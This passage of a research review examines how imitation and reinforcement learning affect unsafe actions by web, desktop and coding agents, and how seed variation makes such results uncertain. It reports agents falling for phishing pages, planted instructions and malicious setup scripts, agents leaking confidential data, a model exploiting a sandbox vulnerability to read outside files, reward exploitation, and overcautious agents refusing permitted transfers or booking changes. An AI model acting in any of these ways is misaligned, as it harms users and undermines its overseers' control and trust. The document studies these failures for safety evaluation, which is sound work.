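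The test scores outcomes, so it counts typing a password into a phishing page as harm, but not merely opening the page. Each agent gets three attempts at every task, and an attack counts as successful if any attempt ends in harm, which makes the attack success rate higher than the chance of harm in a single attempt. If every task were equally dangerous and attempts were independent, a 35% chance of harm per attempt would give an attack success rate of about 73%.

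The rate was 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Six open-weight agents ranged from 94% to 99%, and all six went ahead with every task in at least one attempt. When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. In the tasks with malicious code, both Claude models read the project's instructions and ran its setup scripts without opening the scripts first.

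Rates like these depend heavily on the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in only 9.0% of OS-Harm's tasks in the same researchers' tests. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a 2026 study of phone agents, found that some agents accept a harmful request at first and refuse partway through, so testing only the first step understates refusals. Four open agents in the study never refused.

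### Why failure can look like safety

An agent that can't fill in a form can't give its password to a phishing page. If an agent refuses a share $r$ of harmful tasks and completes the harm in a share $c$ of the rest, its attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=(1-r)\,c .$$

Training can raise an agent's attack success rate even if it also makes the agent refuse more often. Suppose an agent refuses no harmful tasks and completes 20% of them before training, then refuses 20% and completes 60% of the rest afterwards. Its attack success rate rises from 20% to 48%. The rate can also be lower for reasons other than refusal. OpenCUA-72B had lower rates than its 32-billion-parameter relative on two categories of OS-BLIND, which Ding, Zhai and colleagues attribute to hallucination over several steps rather than refusal.

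Some benchmarks correct for agents that seem safe only because they lack the skill to finish a task. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless version that needs the same workflow, and counts the risky task only if the agent completes the harmless one in all four attempts. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) leaves out tasks in which a phone agent never reaches the planted attack. If an agent does harm in 30 of 100 tasks but fails to reach the attack in 40, the raw rate of harm is 30%, while the corrected rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

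*SABER* (2026) reports the outcomes separately for coding agents. Across all models, 64.6% of runs ended in harm, 20.7% completed the task safely, 2.2% ended in a justified refusal, and 12.5% failed because the agent was unable to do the task. A benchmark that counted every harmless run as safe would give these agents a safety score of 35.4%, even though over a third of those runs were failures from inability.

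Measured harm can change without new training. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests coding agents that control physical equipment, GPT-6-Astra's attack success rate rose from 72.2% at low reasoning effort to 94.3% at high effort, with no refusals at either setting. Judging from the percentages, each setting had only about 35 episodes, but the rise is large.

Judge models can make the opposite mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A drop in ability can therefore raise or lower a safety score, depending on the test's criteria for harm.

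### Imitating harmless web tasks

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SFT on harmless agent demonstrations makes a model more dangerous. The researchers trained three chat models on web navigation and tested them on ordinary tasks from WebArena-Lite and harmful ones from WebDojo, a benchmark they built. The figures in the table are percentages before and after SFT, and the last column is calculated from the previous two.

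| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Attack success | Refusals | Harm completed when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 35 → 67 |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 28 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 15 → 65 |

Attack success at least doubled in all three models after training. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often than before, so their whole increase came from completing more of the tasks they attempted. Llama refused less often, which contributed to its increase, but if it had still completed only 35% of the tasks it didn't refuse, its attack success would have reached about 32% instead of 62%.

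The percentages are consistent with a set of 63 harmful tasks. Llama's increase, from 15 tasks to 39, is far too large to be noise, but Qwen's extra refusals amount to only six tasks, which could be noise. A later test in the same paper gives the trained Llama agent an attack success rate of 76.2% and no refusals, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the change.

Loss of caution is easier to see in agents that write and run code. After SFT on harmless coding demonstrations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success on ordinary tasks rose from 50.8% to 83.9%, but its attack success also rose, from 50.2% to 77.8%, and its refusals fell from 19.9% to 3.2%. Llama's success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%, but its attack success rose from 43.4% to 66.1%. The ordinary tasks take place in a simulated household, while the harmful ones involve running risky code, so Llama may have gained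 relevant skills that the household tasks didn't measure.

Hahm and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the first few words of a response. Before SFT, every refusal by Llama on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Agent demonstrations start directly on the task, and after training the model assigned much higher probability to such openings, even for harmful requests.

Forcing every response to begin with "I can't" made the web agent refuse every harmful task, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. Prefix Injection Guard searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds, guided by the best ones from earlier rounds. Each opening's score is the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks plus its refusal rate on harmful ones. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, and lowered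 ordinary performance by 1.8 points. The method requires no retraining, so a developer could add it however training compute is divided between imitation and reinforcement learning.

None of these agents went through RL, so the study can't show whether more RL and less SFT would have been safer. RL that made agents better at ordinary web tasks could, in the same way, lead them to complete more of the harmful ones.

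### Leaks after harmless tool-use data

Better performance is a weaker explanation for harmful acts that take little skill. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent using software tools. The study then ran the trained models 1,000 times through a scenario that gave them a goal and an opportunity to leak confidential information.

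| Training data | Leaking rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3 |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 |
| Harmful records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6 |
| Harmful records | 24.9 |

Harmless data written by Gemini more than tripled the leaking rate, and deleting the harmful steps from the other records made no difference. In their arithmetic experiments, by contrast, Khalifa and colleagues kept exploitation near zero by removing each bad demonstration completely. Dixit removed only individual steps and kept the rest of each record, which Gemini had written as a harmful example. Something in the choice or order of the remaining actions may have carried over, although Dixit's study doesn't identify what.

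None of these models scored lower on a standard test of general knowledge, and none schemed in a separate set of scenarios. The leaking result comes from a single prompt, so the rates are weak evidence about other situations, even with narrow margins of error. The records are written to look like RL rollouts, but all the training was SFT, and Dixit makes no claim about what actual RL would do.

### Safe demonstrations, then RL for capability

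The closest test of both stages is SCOPE, a desktop agent from Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by SFT on 2,740 demonstrations of three kinds:

- 2,199 of ordinary tasks
- 460 in which the agent noticed a hazard, avoided it and finished the task
- 81 in which the agent refused, because the request was harmful or no safe way to complete it existed

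The researchers made ordinary tasks hazardous by adding a deceptive pop-up, planted text, a phishing page, stray login details or a malicious note. The user's goal stayed the same and could still be reached safely. A program checked for the hazard after every action, so an agent that clicked a fake pop-up couldn't avoid detection by hiding the evidence afterwards. The researchers kept only attempts that finished the task without triggering the hazard.

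The RL stage then used GRPO on a separate set of ordinary tasks and rewarded completion but not safety. The table gives success on OSWorld and the attack-avoidance rate (100 minus the attack success rate) on OS-BLIND.

| Training | OSWorld success (%) | Attack avoidance (%) | Attacks avoided, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8 | 5.0 | 15 |
| SFT on ordinary tasks | 49.0 | 6.7 | 20 |
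| SFT on ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 | 39 |
| SFT on ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 | 203 |
| SFT on ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 | 200 |
| SFT on all three kinds | 49.7 | 66.3 | 199 |
| SFT on all three kinds, then RL | 54.2 | 64.3 | 193 |

The five SFT versions had the same number of training steps, so differences between them come from the data or from chance. SFT on ordinary tasks barely changed how many attacks Qwen3.5-9B avoided. The model avoided only 15 before SFT, so the number could not fall much. This may explain why the result differs from that of the web agents that became much more dangerous after similar training.

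Removing the 81 refusals from the full mixture cut avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. The refusals made up 3% of the demonstrations and probably a smaller share of the training steps, since refusals tend to be short. Kang, Yin and colleagues suggest that the model could already refuse, but that training on task completion included no examples of when to stop. This explanation is consistent with the web agents losing their usual opening words.

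The demonstrations of avoiding hazards had a smaller effect on safety. Adding them to SFT on ordinary tasks helped the agent avoid only 19 more attacks in total, even though the training data covered pop-ups and phishing pages, which account for 114 of OS-BLIND's 300 tasks. The demonstrations appear to have been more useful for preserving the agent's ability to complete tasks. When the researchers replaced them with extra refusals, the agent avoided about as many attacks, but its OSWorld success fell by 6.5 points.

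### What counts as avoiding an attack

The attack-avoidance measure doesn't distinguish finishing a task safely from refusing it or failing, so an agent that refused every task or crashed at the first step would score 100%. Kang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge this. It is a serious concern because the ablations show that refusals account for most of the gain.

Success on OSWorld partly tests whether the agent refuses too much. The full mixture did as well there as SFT on ordinary tasks, so the agent wasn't refusing everything. But OSWorld doesn't add hazards to its tasks, so SCOPE might still abandon a job whenever something looks suspicious, even when it could close a pop-up and carry on. Ding, Zhai and colleagues found many needless refusals when they tested MirrorGuard, an add-on defence. It cut one agent's attack success rate to 16.0% but refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks.

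The effect of RL on avoidance is also uncertain. RL raised OSWorld success by 4.5 points, or about 16 tasks, and lowered avoidance by 2.0 points, or six tasks. If the two OS-BLIND tests are treated as independent, the change in avoidance has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of almost 10 points to a gain of nearly 6, and this range does not account for variation between training runs.

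RL was also brief. It ran for at most 100 updates, each with eight attempts at each of four tasks, or 3,200 attempts in total, and its learning rate was a fifteenth of that used for SFT. Safe behavior that lasts through 100 updates may still be lost over the 1,000 that OS-Helix received.

In SCOPE, a short RL stage kept most of the caution the agent had learned from refusals. Kang, Yin and colleagues didn't run RL on the original model or after SFT on ordinary tasks alone, so the paper doesn't show how RL affects an agent that never learned from those refusals. It also doesn't show what would happen if RL took a larger share of the budget. A second RL run from the intermediate checkpoint, which had 45.4% success on OSWorld and 52.3% avoidance, would have tested an earlier switch to RL, but the paper reports none.

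### Why released agents cannot settle the question

The same paper compares SCOPE with released agents. A selection shows how little can be learned about the split from finished models.

| Agent | OSWorld success (%) | Attack avoidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9 | 10.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0 | 2.3 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1 | 6.0 |
| ComputerRL | 48.9 | 14.0 |
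| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 5.0 |

ComputerRL, which alternates RL with SFT, avoided more attacks than every other open agent in the comparison except SCOPE. Its RL may not be the reason, because the agents also differ in their starting models, size, demonstrations and earlier safety training, any of which could explain a gap of a few points. Qwen3-VL-8B has an avoidance rate close to ComputerRL's but much lower success on OSWorld, so it may have avoided some attacks through lack of ability.

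Hidden differences between developers' training data, even a few dozen refusals, could outweigh any effect of the split between imitation and reinforcement learning. In SCOPE's ablations, 81 demonstrations changed avoidance by 53 points with the number of SFT steps held constant. The open agents from other developers span only 13 points, from 1.0% to 14.0%.

The teacher's score is also a poor guide to the student's safety. Qwen3.7-Plus, which wrote SCOPE's demonstrations of ordinary tasks, avoided only 5.0% of attacks, while its student avoided 66.3%. SCOPE's rates for several released agents match those from OS-BLIND's original test, which counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts caused harm. SCOPE's test settings don't include the number of attempts its own models had, and fewer than three would have made them look safer.

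### When RL wears away caution

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports a less reassuring result than SCOPE. It tests a medical agent that handles prescription refill requests and can ask questions before deciding. SFT on a safety procedure made the agent ask more questions. Its score on high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195, but its overall score fell from 0.386 to 0.318, largely because it investigated harmless cases too thoroughly.

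Ordinary GRPO then raised the overall score to 0.431 by making the agent ask fewer questions, but the high-risk score dropped to 0.032, well below the original model's. Judged only by the overall score, RL would have looked successful. A version of RL with finer credit assignment ended only slightly higher on the high-risk score, at 0.043, although it had preserved that score at an early checkpoint. Stopping RL early might therefore have saved some of the caution.

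The reward encouraged the agent to ask fewer questions. Questions delay every case but prevent harm in only a few, so an agent can raise its average reward by asking fewer. A web agent could learn to skip confirmation screens for the same reason. SCOPE's reward also gave the agent no credit for stopping at a hazard, but its RL tasks didn't deliberately include hazards, so RL had fewer occasions to reinforce carelessness.

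Tests of chat models differ on whether SFT or RL leaves a model safer. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that SFT for reasoning made models more harmful, while RL with automatically checked answers left their safety about the same. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one branch of the OLMo 3 family was safest after SFT. The unsafe-answer rate on a set of harmful requests was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT for instruction following, and 3.9% after the later preference training and RL. On a second test, the rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of training.

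These results are compatible if the training data affect safety more than whether the stage is SFT or RL. SFT data for mathematics or web navigation contain few requests that a model should refuse, while SFT data for a general assistant usually include some. The OLMo stages differ in both data and objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose over the first one or two epochs of SFT and then fell. Switching to RL early could therefore mean starting RL when the model is least safe, although nobody has tested this in an agent.

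### Training on broken rules

A developer can also train an agent to be safer using its own attempts. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program that checks each tool call against a written policy. Companies often use such programs to block forbidden calls, but Yu used the program's decisions as training data for agents in simulated banking, travel and office work, where attackers had planted instructions in the material the agents read.

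Rejection fine-tuning first trained the model on attempts that completed the task without a forbidden call. DPO, the preference method from the annotation study, then contrasted those attempts with ones that broke a rule, each cut off just after the forbidden call. The main results for Qwen3-8B on unseen user tasks were as follows.

| Training | Attempts with a violation (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
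|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, successes only | 30.8 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, rule-abiding successes | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| The same, then DPO against violations | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| The same, then DPO against failures without violations | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |

Imitating good attempts reduced violations a little, but much less than learning from rule-breaking ones. In the last row, where the bad examples contained no violations, DPO barely changed the violation rate, so DPO alone wasn't responsible for the larger reduction. The DPO figures in the table are averages over three training seeds. The violation rate of a second model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 37.3% to 10.2% in one run.

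The rule checker also blocks some legitimate calls, and the agents began to avoid tools that the policy often restricts. In one run, permitted money transfers by Qwen3-8B fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. The success rate on travel tasks that required a change to the user's records fell from 64.3% to zero. The smaller model completed 38.0% of its tasks after training, down from 48.6%.

The extreme case is an airline customer-service test in which the agent, after DPO, changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations. It therefore broke no rules about changing bookings, and it still passed 31.7% of the time because some tasks required no change. Yu reports the number of changes alongside the violation rate, which reveals this failure.

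The agent generates its attempts before training and DPO reuses them, so the method doesn't measure a split between SFT and online RL. It does suggest that rule-breaking attempts are worth keeping. GRPO could also learn from them if the reward reflected the violation, as it did in the penalty experiments of *Shortcuts and Boundaries*.

### What developers disclose

Developers also report unsafe actions by much stronger agents, but usually for finished models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the model exploited a sandbox vulnerability during an outside partner's tests and read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the severity as low. An incident in a finished model can't be attributed to SFT or RL. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the training summary in the system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was essentially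 unchanged from earlier ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the same card reports signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The model's behaviour in ordinary use could therefore differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares training stages. Relative to the SFT model, safety RL improved refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and a later stage partly reversed both changes.

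### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to vary the split between imitation and RL at a fixed amount of compute and also measure unsafe actions by web or computer-use agents. SCOPE's data would suit such a study. Researchers could run SFT with and without the 81 refusals, start RL from several checkpoints of each version, and stop every run at the same total compute. Testing both versions would show whether RL reduces the caution learned from the refusals and whether it affects the safety of an agent trained without them.

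The test would have to report refusals, safe completions and failures separately, and include ordinary tasks to detect excessive refusal. It would also need more tasks than OS-BLIND has. At an avoidance rate of about 65%, each agent would need roughly 730 independent test tasks for a difference of 5 percentage points between two agents to equal two standard errors.

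## What repeated training runs show about variation across seeds

However, extra test tasks would not reduce the variation between training runs. Vattikonda and colleagues link this concern to two earlier papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025). By their account, the second paper found that many reported gains are sensitive to details such as the random seed and prompt format.

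### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs between repeats | What researchers must repeat to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Which tasks the benchmark contains | The test, with new tasks |
| Sampling during the test | The agent's random choices and the environment's behaviour | The test, with the same agent and tasks |
| RL seed | The order of practice tasks and the rollouts the model happens to produce | RL, from the same SFT checkpoint |
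| SFT seed | The order of demonstrations and the starting values of any added weights | SFT and everything after it |
| Selection | Which checkpoint, settings or runs the researchers report | The whole search |

The first four can push a score up or down. Selection mostly pushes it up, because researchers report the runs that did well.

An error bar calculated from passed and failed test episodes covers the first two sources at most. Adding RL seeds covers the third. To cover the fourth, researchers have to repeat the whole pipeline. Suppose they run SFT $S$ times, start $R$ RL runs from each SFT checkpoint, and test every finished agent on $E$ episodes. Leaving aside the choice of test tasks, the variance of the average score is

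$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{SFT}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{RL}}^2}{SR}+\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{test}}^2}{SRE}.$$

If $S=1$, adding RL runs does not reduce the first term. For example, if the standard deviation is 4 points between SFT seeds and 1 point between RL seeds, with very little test noise, the average of three RL runs from one SFT checkpoint has a standard error of 4.0 points. With three complete pipelines, each with one RL run, the standard error is 2.4 points. The second design needs two more SFT runs, which add little to the total compute when RL takes most of it.

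### How the ServiceNow study chose its runs

Vattikonda and colleagues describe the number of runs behind their results in more than one way. They averaged the compute curves over two seeds, but their evaluation protocol refers to an average over four selected runs. The note to the main results defines each error as the average of two standard errors, one for each of the top two seeds.

An error defined this way includes variation from testing but not from training, and its size is hard to explain. GPT-4o's error on held-out WorkArena tasks is 5.9 points, which is what 70 independent episodes would give. The error for the agent trained with SFT and then RL is only 2.0 points, which would take about 510 episodes, but two runs on that test provide 140 and four provide 280. Perhaps the researchers tested each agent several times.

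RL started from the best-performing SFT run, which was also in the top 10% of SFT trials by average success during training. To treat RL equally, the researchers averaged the best two of ten RL trials to approximate the 90th percentile. If scores are normally distributed, this approximation is very close, because the best two of ten average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the 90th percentile is at 1.28.

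Comparing SFT and RL runs at equal percentiles is fair only if scores vary equally in both stages. If the standard deviation is 1 point between SFT runs and 4 points between RL runs, the same selection adds about 1.3 points to SFT and 5.1 to RL. The researchers also selected the combined agents twice, first by choosing an SFT run to start from and then by keeping only the best RL trials. If the standard deviation between RL runs is 3 points, the second selection alone adds about 3.8 points on whatever measure the researchers used to pick the best trials. That is more than the 2.4-point gain on held-out WorkArena tasks and about a third of the 12.0-point gain on held-out MiniWoB++ goals. For a developer who can train only once, the average of all ten trials would be a better guide.

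The choice of checkpoint adds a little more variation. For each run, the researchers averaged the scores on held-out goals over three consecutive checkpoints, picked the checkpoint with the highest smoothed score, and reported its unsmoothed score. Smoothing makes one lucky test less likely to determine the choice. But the researchers used the held-out goals both to choose the checkpoint and to score it, so those scores are somewhat inflated. They did not use the held-out tasks to choose checkpoints.

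### A bootstrap over 1,370 runs

The study's recommended RL settings come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling existing data. The procedure for one setting, such as whether to use a curriculum, is as follows.

1. Give each completed run a weight of one divided by the number of runs that share its value of the setting. Rarely tried values then get as many draws in total as common ones.
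2. Draw a new collection of runs with these weights, putting each run back after drawing it. Some runs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Find the run with the highest score in the collection and credit its value with a win.
4. For each value, also record the highest score that any run with that value reached.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of wins is the value's win rate, and the recorded scores give its 95% interval.

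The procedure uses the best score rather than the average because settings interact. A large batch may need a different learning rate, and averaging over bad learning rates would make the large batch look worse than it is.

Suppose a sweep has two runs without a curriculum, which scored 64 and 55, and two runs with one, which scored 60 and 52. If we draw four runs from these with replacement, the 64 appears in 68% of draws and is always the highest score when it does. Adding the draws where 55 is the highest score gives "no curriculum" a win rate of 74%. The win rate would still be 74% if the two settings were equally good and the run that scored 64 was lucky.

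Adding runs helps less than one might expect. With a few hundred runs and equal weights, the best run appears in about 63% of the resampled collections and wins every one of them. The second-best run wins another 23% and the third-best 9%, so three runs account for about 95% of the wins. The win rate is therefore closer to a description of the settings that the top few runs happened to have, although Vattikonda and colleagues interpret it as an estimated probability that a value belongs to the global optimum.

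### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

In an appendix, the researchers argue that their bootstrap is unbiased and consistent for the best achievable score, appealing to the central limit theorem and the law of large numbers. Those theorems are about averages. The maximum is a textbook case in which the ordinary bootstrap breaks down, and the reason takes one line to derive. If $M$ is the best score among $n$ runs and $M^*$ is the best score in a resampled collection of the same size, then

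$$P(M^*=M)=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n}\;\longrightarrow\;1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.63 .$$

If the team repeated the entire sweep with fresh runs, the new best score would almost never equal the old one exactly, and it would be higher about half the time. The bootstrap can't produce a higher score because it only resamples the observed scores, so the upper end of a 95% percentile interval is just the best score observed. More runs don't fix this, because the chance that a resample includes the best score stays at about 63% as $n$ grows.

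A similar claim is true. If the search covers the good settings and scores have no noise, the best observed score approaches the best achievable one as runs accumulate. This makes the estimate consistent, but it doesn't make the interval around it valid. The appendix also describes the estimate as unbiased but then gives a bias that shrinks with the number of runs, which is a contradiction. With real runs, untried settings bias the estimate downward and lucky seeds bias it upward.

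The weighting in step 1 also tends to give less explored values of a setting narrower intervals, even though the researchers know less about them. This happens because the best run of a less explored value appears in more of the resampled collections. If a setting has two values and one accounts for a quarter of the runs, that value's best run appears in about 86% of the collections, compared with about 49% for the other value's best run.

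The intervals show how much the best score depends on a few particular runs being in the pool. They capture some seed variation, because each run had its own seed. They don't cover a new run of the best recipe, a different SFT run behind the two warm-started checkpoints, or settings outside the sweep. Retraining the best recipe and its closest competitors with new seeds, and reporting only those new runs, would be a far more direct check. I would treat the finding that the best settings change with the amount of SFT as a good reason to retune, but not as a measured effect.

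### Small spreads from a shared starting point

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MLToolBench*, repeated only the RL stage. Their agents do machine-learning engineering, such as diagnosing why a model trains badly and fixing its code. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by SFT on demonstrations from Gemini 3.6 Flash, then ran 100 RL updates with each of three seeds, which changed task order and rollout sampling. With a reward only for the final outcome, the three agents succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of test runs on familiar kinds of task, a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point.

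All three runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the result doesn't reflect variation in SFT. That checkpoint scored 44.4%, and RL added 3.5 points on average. RL without SFT reached 41.2% in what appears to be one run. The estimates of how much each stage adds therefore both depend on a single SFT run, and a different one could have changed them by an unknown amount.

The spread is also surprisingly small. If each agent's 250 test runs were independent coin flips, test noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The observed spread is probably smaller than that for two reasons. First, the agents faced the same 25 tasks ten times each, and an agent that nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others has a steadier total than coin flips would. Second, the researchers used the same evaluation seeds for every agent. This makes the agents easier to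 compare, but they might differ more on a fresh set of tasks.

Yu and colleagues' method, SPICE, adds a reward for useful intermediate steps. It averaged 68.7% on the same tasks, 20.8 points higher than outcome-only training, which is too large a difference to attribute to variation across RL seeds. On ten tasks with unfamiliar data sources or targets, SPICE led by 5.0 points, and its worst run (47%) beat the best outcome-only run (44%). Yu and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint of every run and did not choose seeds or checkpoints by test score, so their results avoid the selection problem in the ServiceNow figures.

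Results are similar for web research agents. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-8B to search for information, open pages and combine the findings. They used three seeds, which changed the data order and the starting values of the LoRA weights. The standard deviations across seeds were 1.0 to 1.5 points on three benchmarks for their two main recipes, and 1.3 to 3.0 points for simpler agents trained in the same study. The often-quoted "below 1.6" therefore covers only the less variable results. One benchmark has 103 tasks, so each task is worth about one point.

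With three runs, even a small spread across seeds leaves some differences uncertain. The better recipe led by 3.6, 2.6 and 2.7 points on the three benchmarks, with 95% intervals of about ±2.5, ±2.4 and ±2.9 calculated from the reported standard deviations. The third lead could therefore be zero, although no single seed reversed the ranking. Liu and colleagues ran most of their ablations only once and say the smaller differences among them are within seed noise.

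### When only the SFT seed changes

The clearest measurement of SFT variation comes from a task very different from computer use. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, which set the data order and the starting LoRA weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe that they had measured from single runs.

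The benchmark's reported sampling error is ±3.4 points, and training variation is described as roughly twice as large. This comparison is imprecise because it seems to compare a range with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between training runs is about two and a half times as large.

Two of the three runs are nearly identical and the third is much worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between seeds. In the bad run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. The paper suggests that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

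Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation could be from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The same calculation for MLToolBench's standard deviation of 1.0 gives a range of 0.5 to 6.3. These ranges overlap, and the models, tasks and tests differ, so the evidence doesn't establish that SFT seeds matter more than RL seeds.

### An effect that changed sign

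Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. To test whether the content of the model's written reasoning affected its decisions, they cut the reasoning off halfway in one test and replaced it with neutral filler of the same length in another. If filler changes more decisions than cutting does, the first half of the reasoning must have affected some decisions. Before training, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 points.

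They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three seeds, rewarding only correct decisions. The gaps were +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points, each statistically significant in a standard test across individual conversations. A researcher who had only the second run (p = 0.0015) would have reported an effect in the opposite direction from the third run's.

These results don't conflict, because the test only assesses whether one trained model would behave the same way on more conversations, not whether another model from the same recipe would. With the three runs as the data, the average gap is 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −20 to +26. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards should count training runs, not test items, and the same applies to comparing switch points.

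### How many runs are enough

Suppose that two recipes each have $n$ runs and that scores vary between runs with an observed standard deviation $s$. The 95% interval for the difference between their averages is

$$\pm\, t_{2n-2}\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $t_{2n-2}$ is the multiplier from Student's t distribution, which is large when there are few runs. The middle column below uses a standard deviation of 3 points. The last column is for a different question, in which no run of a recipe learns to exploit its reward and the developer wants to know how likely exploitation could still be. If the true chance per run is $p$, then $n$ clean runs happen with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the limit is the value of $p$ that makes this 5%.

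| Runs per recipe | 95% interval for the difference in success (points) | Highest plausible chance of exploitation after no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be estimated | 95% |
| 2 | ±12.9 | 78% |
| 3 | ±6.8 | 63% |
| 5 | ±4.4 | 45% |
| 10 | ±2.8 | 26% |

With two runs per recipe, even the ServiceNow study's largest gain from adding RL, 12.0 points, would be too small to distinguish from variation across seeds. Three runs, the number used in MLToolBench, DAGent and the Meta study of transfer between environments, are enough to detect a difference of 7 points but not one of 4. Bringing the upper confidence limit on the share of runs that exploit the reward below 5% takes 59 runs without any exploitation.

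Planning a study requires somewhat more, because a real difference can look small by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the usual formula for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$:

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

With a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 8 runs per recipe, and detecting 2.4 points takes about 33. OpenWebRL's main run took 300 hours, so comparing two recipes with 8 runs each, 16 runs of that length, would occupy the same processors for 4,800 hours.

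Many agent studies still rely on one training run. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) changed GRPO so that a long failed attempt no longer outweighs a short successful one. They tested the change in ALFWorld and WebShop, using a single seed for their main comparisons. Success in ALFWorld rose by 9.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.0 points for one with 3 billion. On ordinary WebShop tasks, it rose by 4.7 points for the smaller model but fell by 7.8 points for the larger one.

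The percentages match what a test of 128 episodes could produce. If the test was that size, test noise alone gives each ALFWorld gain a standard error of about 5 points, and any variation between runs would add to that. The two gains are consistent with each other, and the larger ALFWorld model also did better on average with the method in extra runs with two seeds, so the method may well help on ALFWorld. The WebShop results could reflect a real difference between model sizes or only noise. Zhang and colleagues expected weaker effects on WebShop, where failed attempts are not much longer than successful ones.

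### Do safety measures vary more than success rates?

No study of web or computer-use agents reports success and unsafe actions across enough seeds to compare how much each varies. Exploitation probably varies a great deal, because GRPO reinforces a loophole once a model finds it, so a run tends to end with either very little exploitation or a lot. If half of all runs exploit a loophole in 90% of attempts and the rest never do, the average rate is 45%, which is far from the rate in any single run, and the standard deviation is 45 points. Success rates in the same runs might differ by only a few points, especially if the checker counts exploits as successes.

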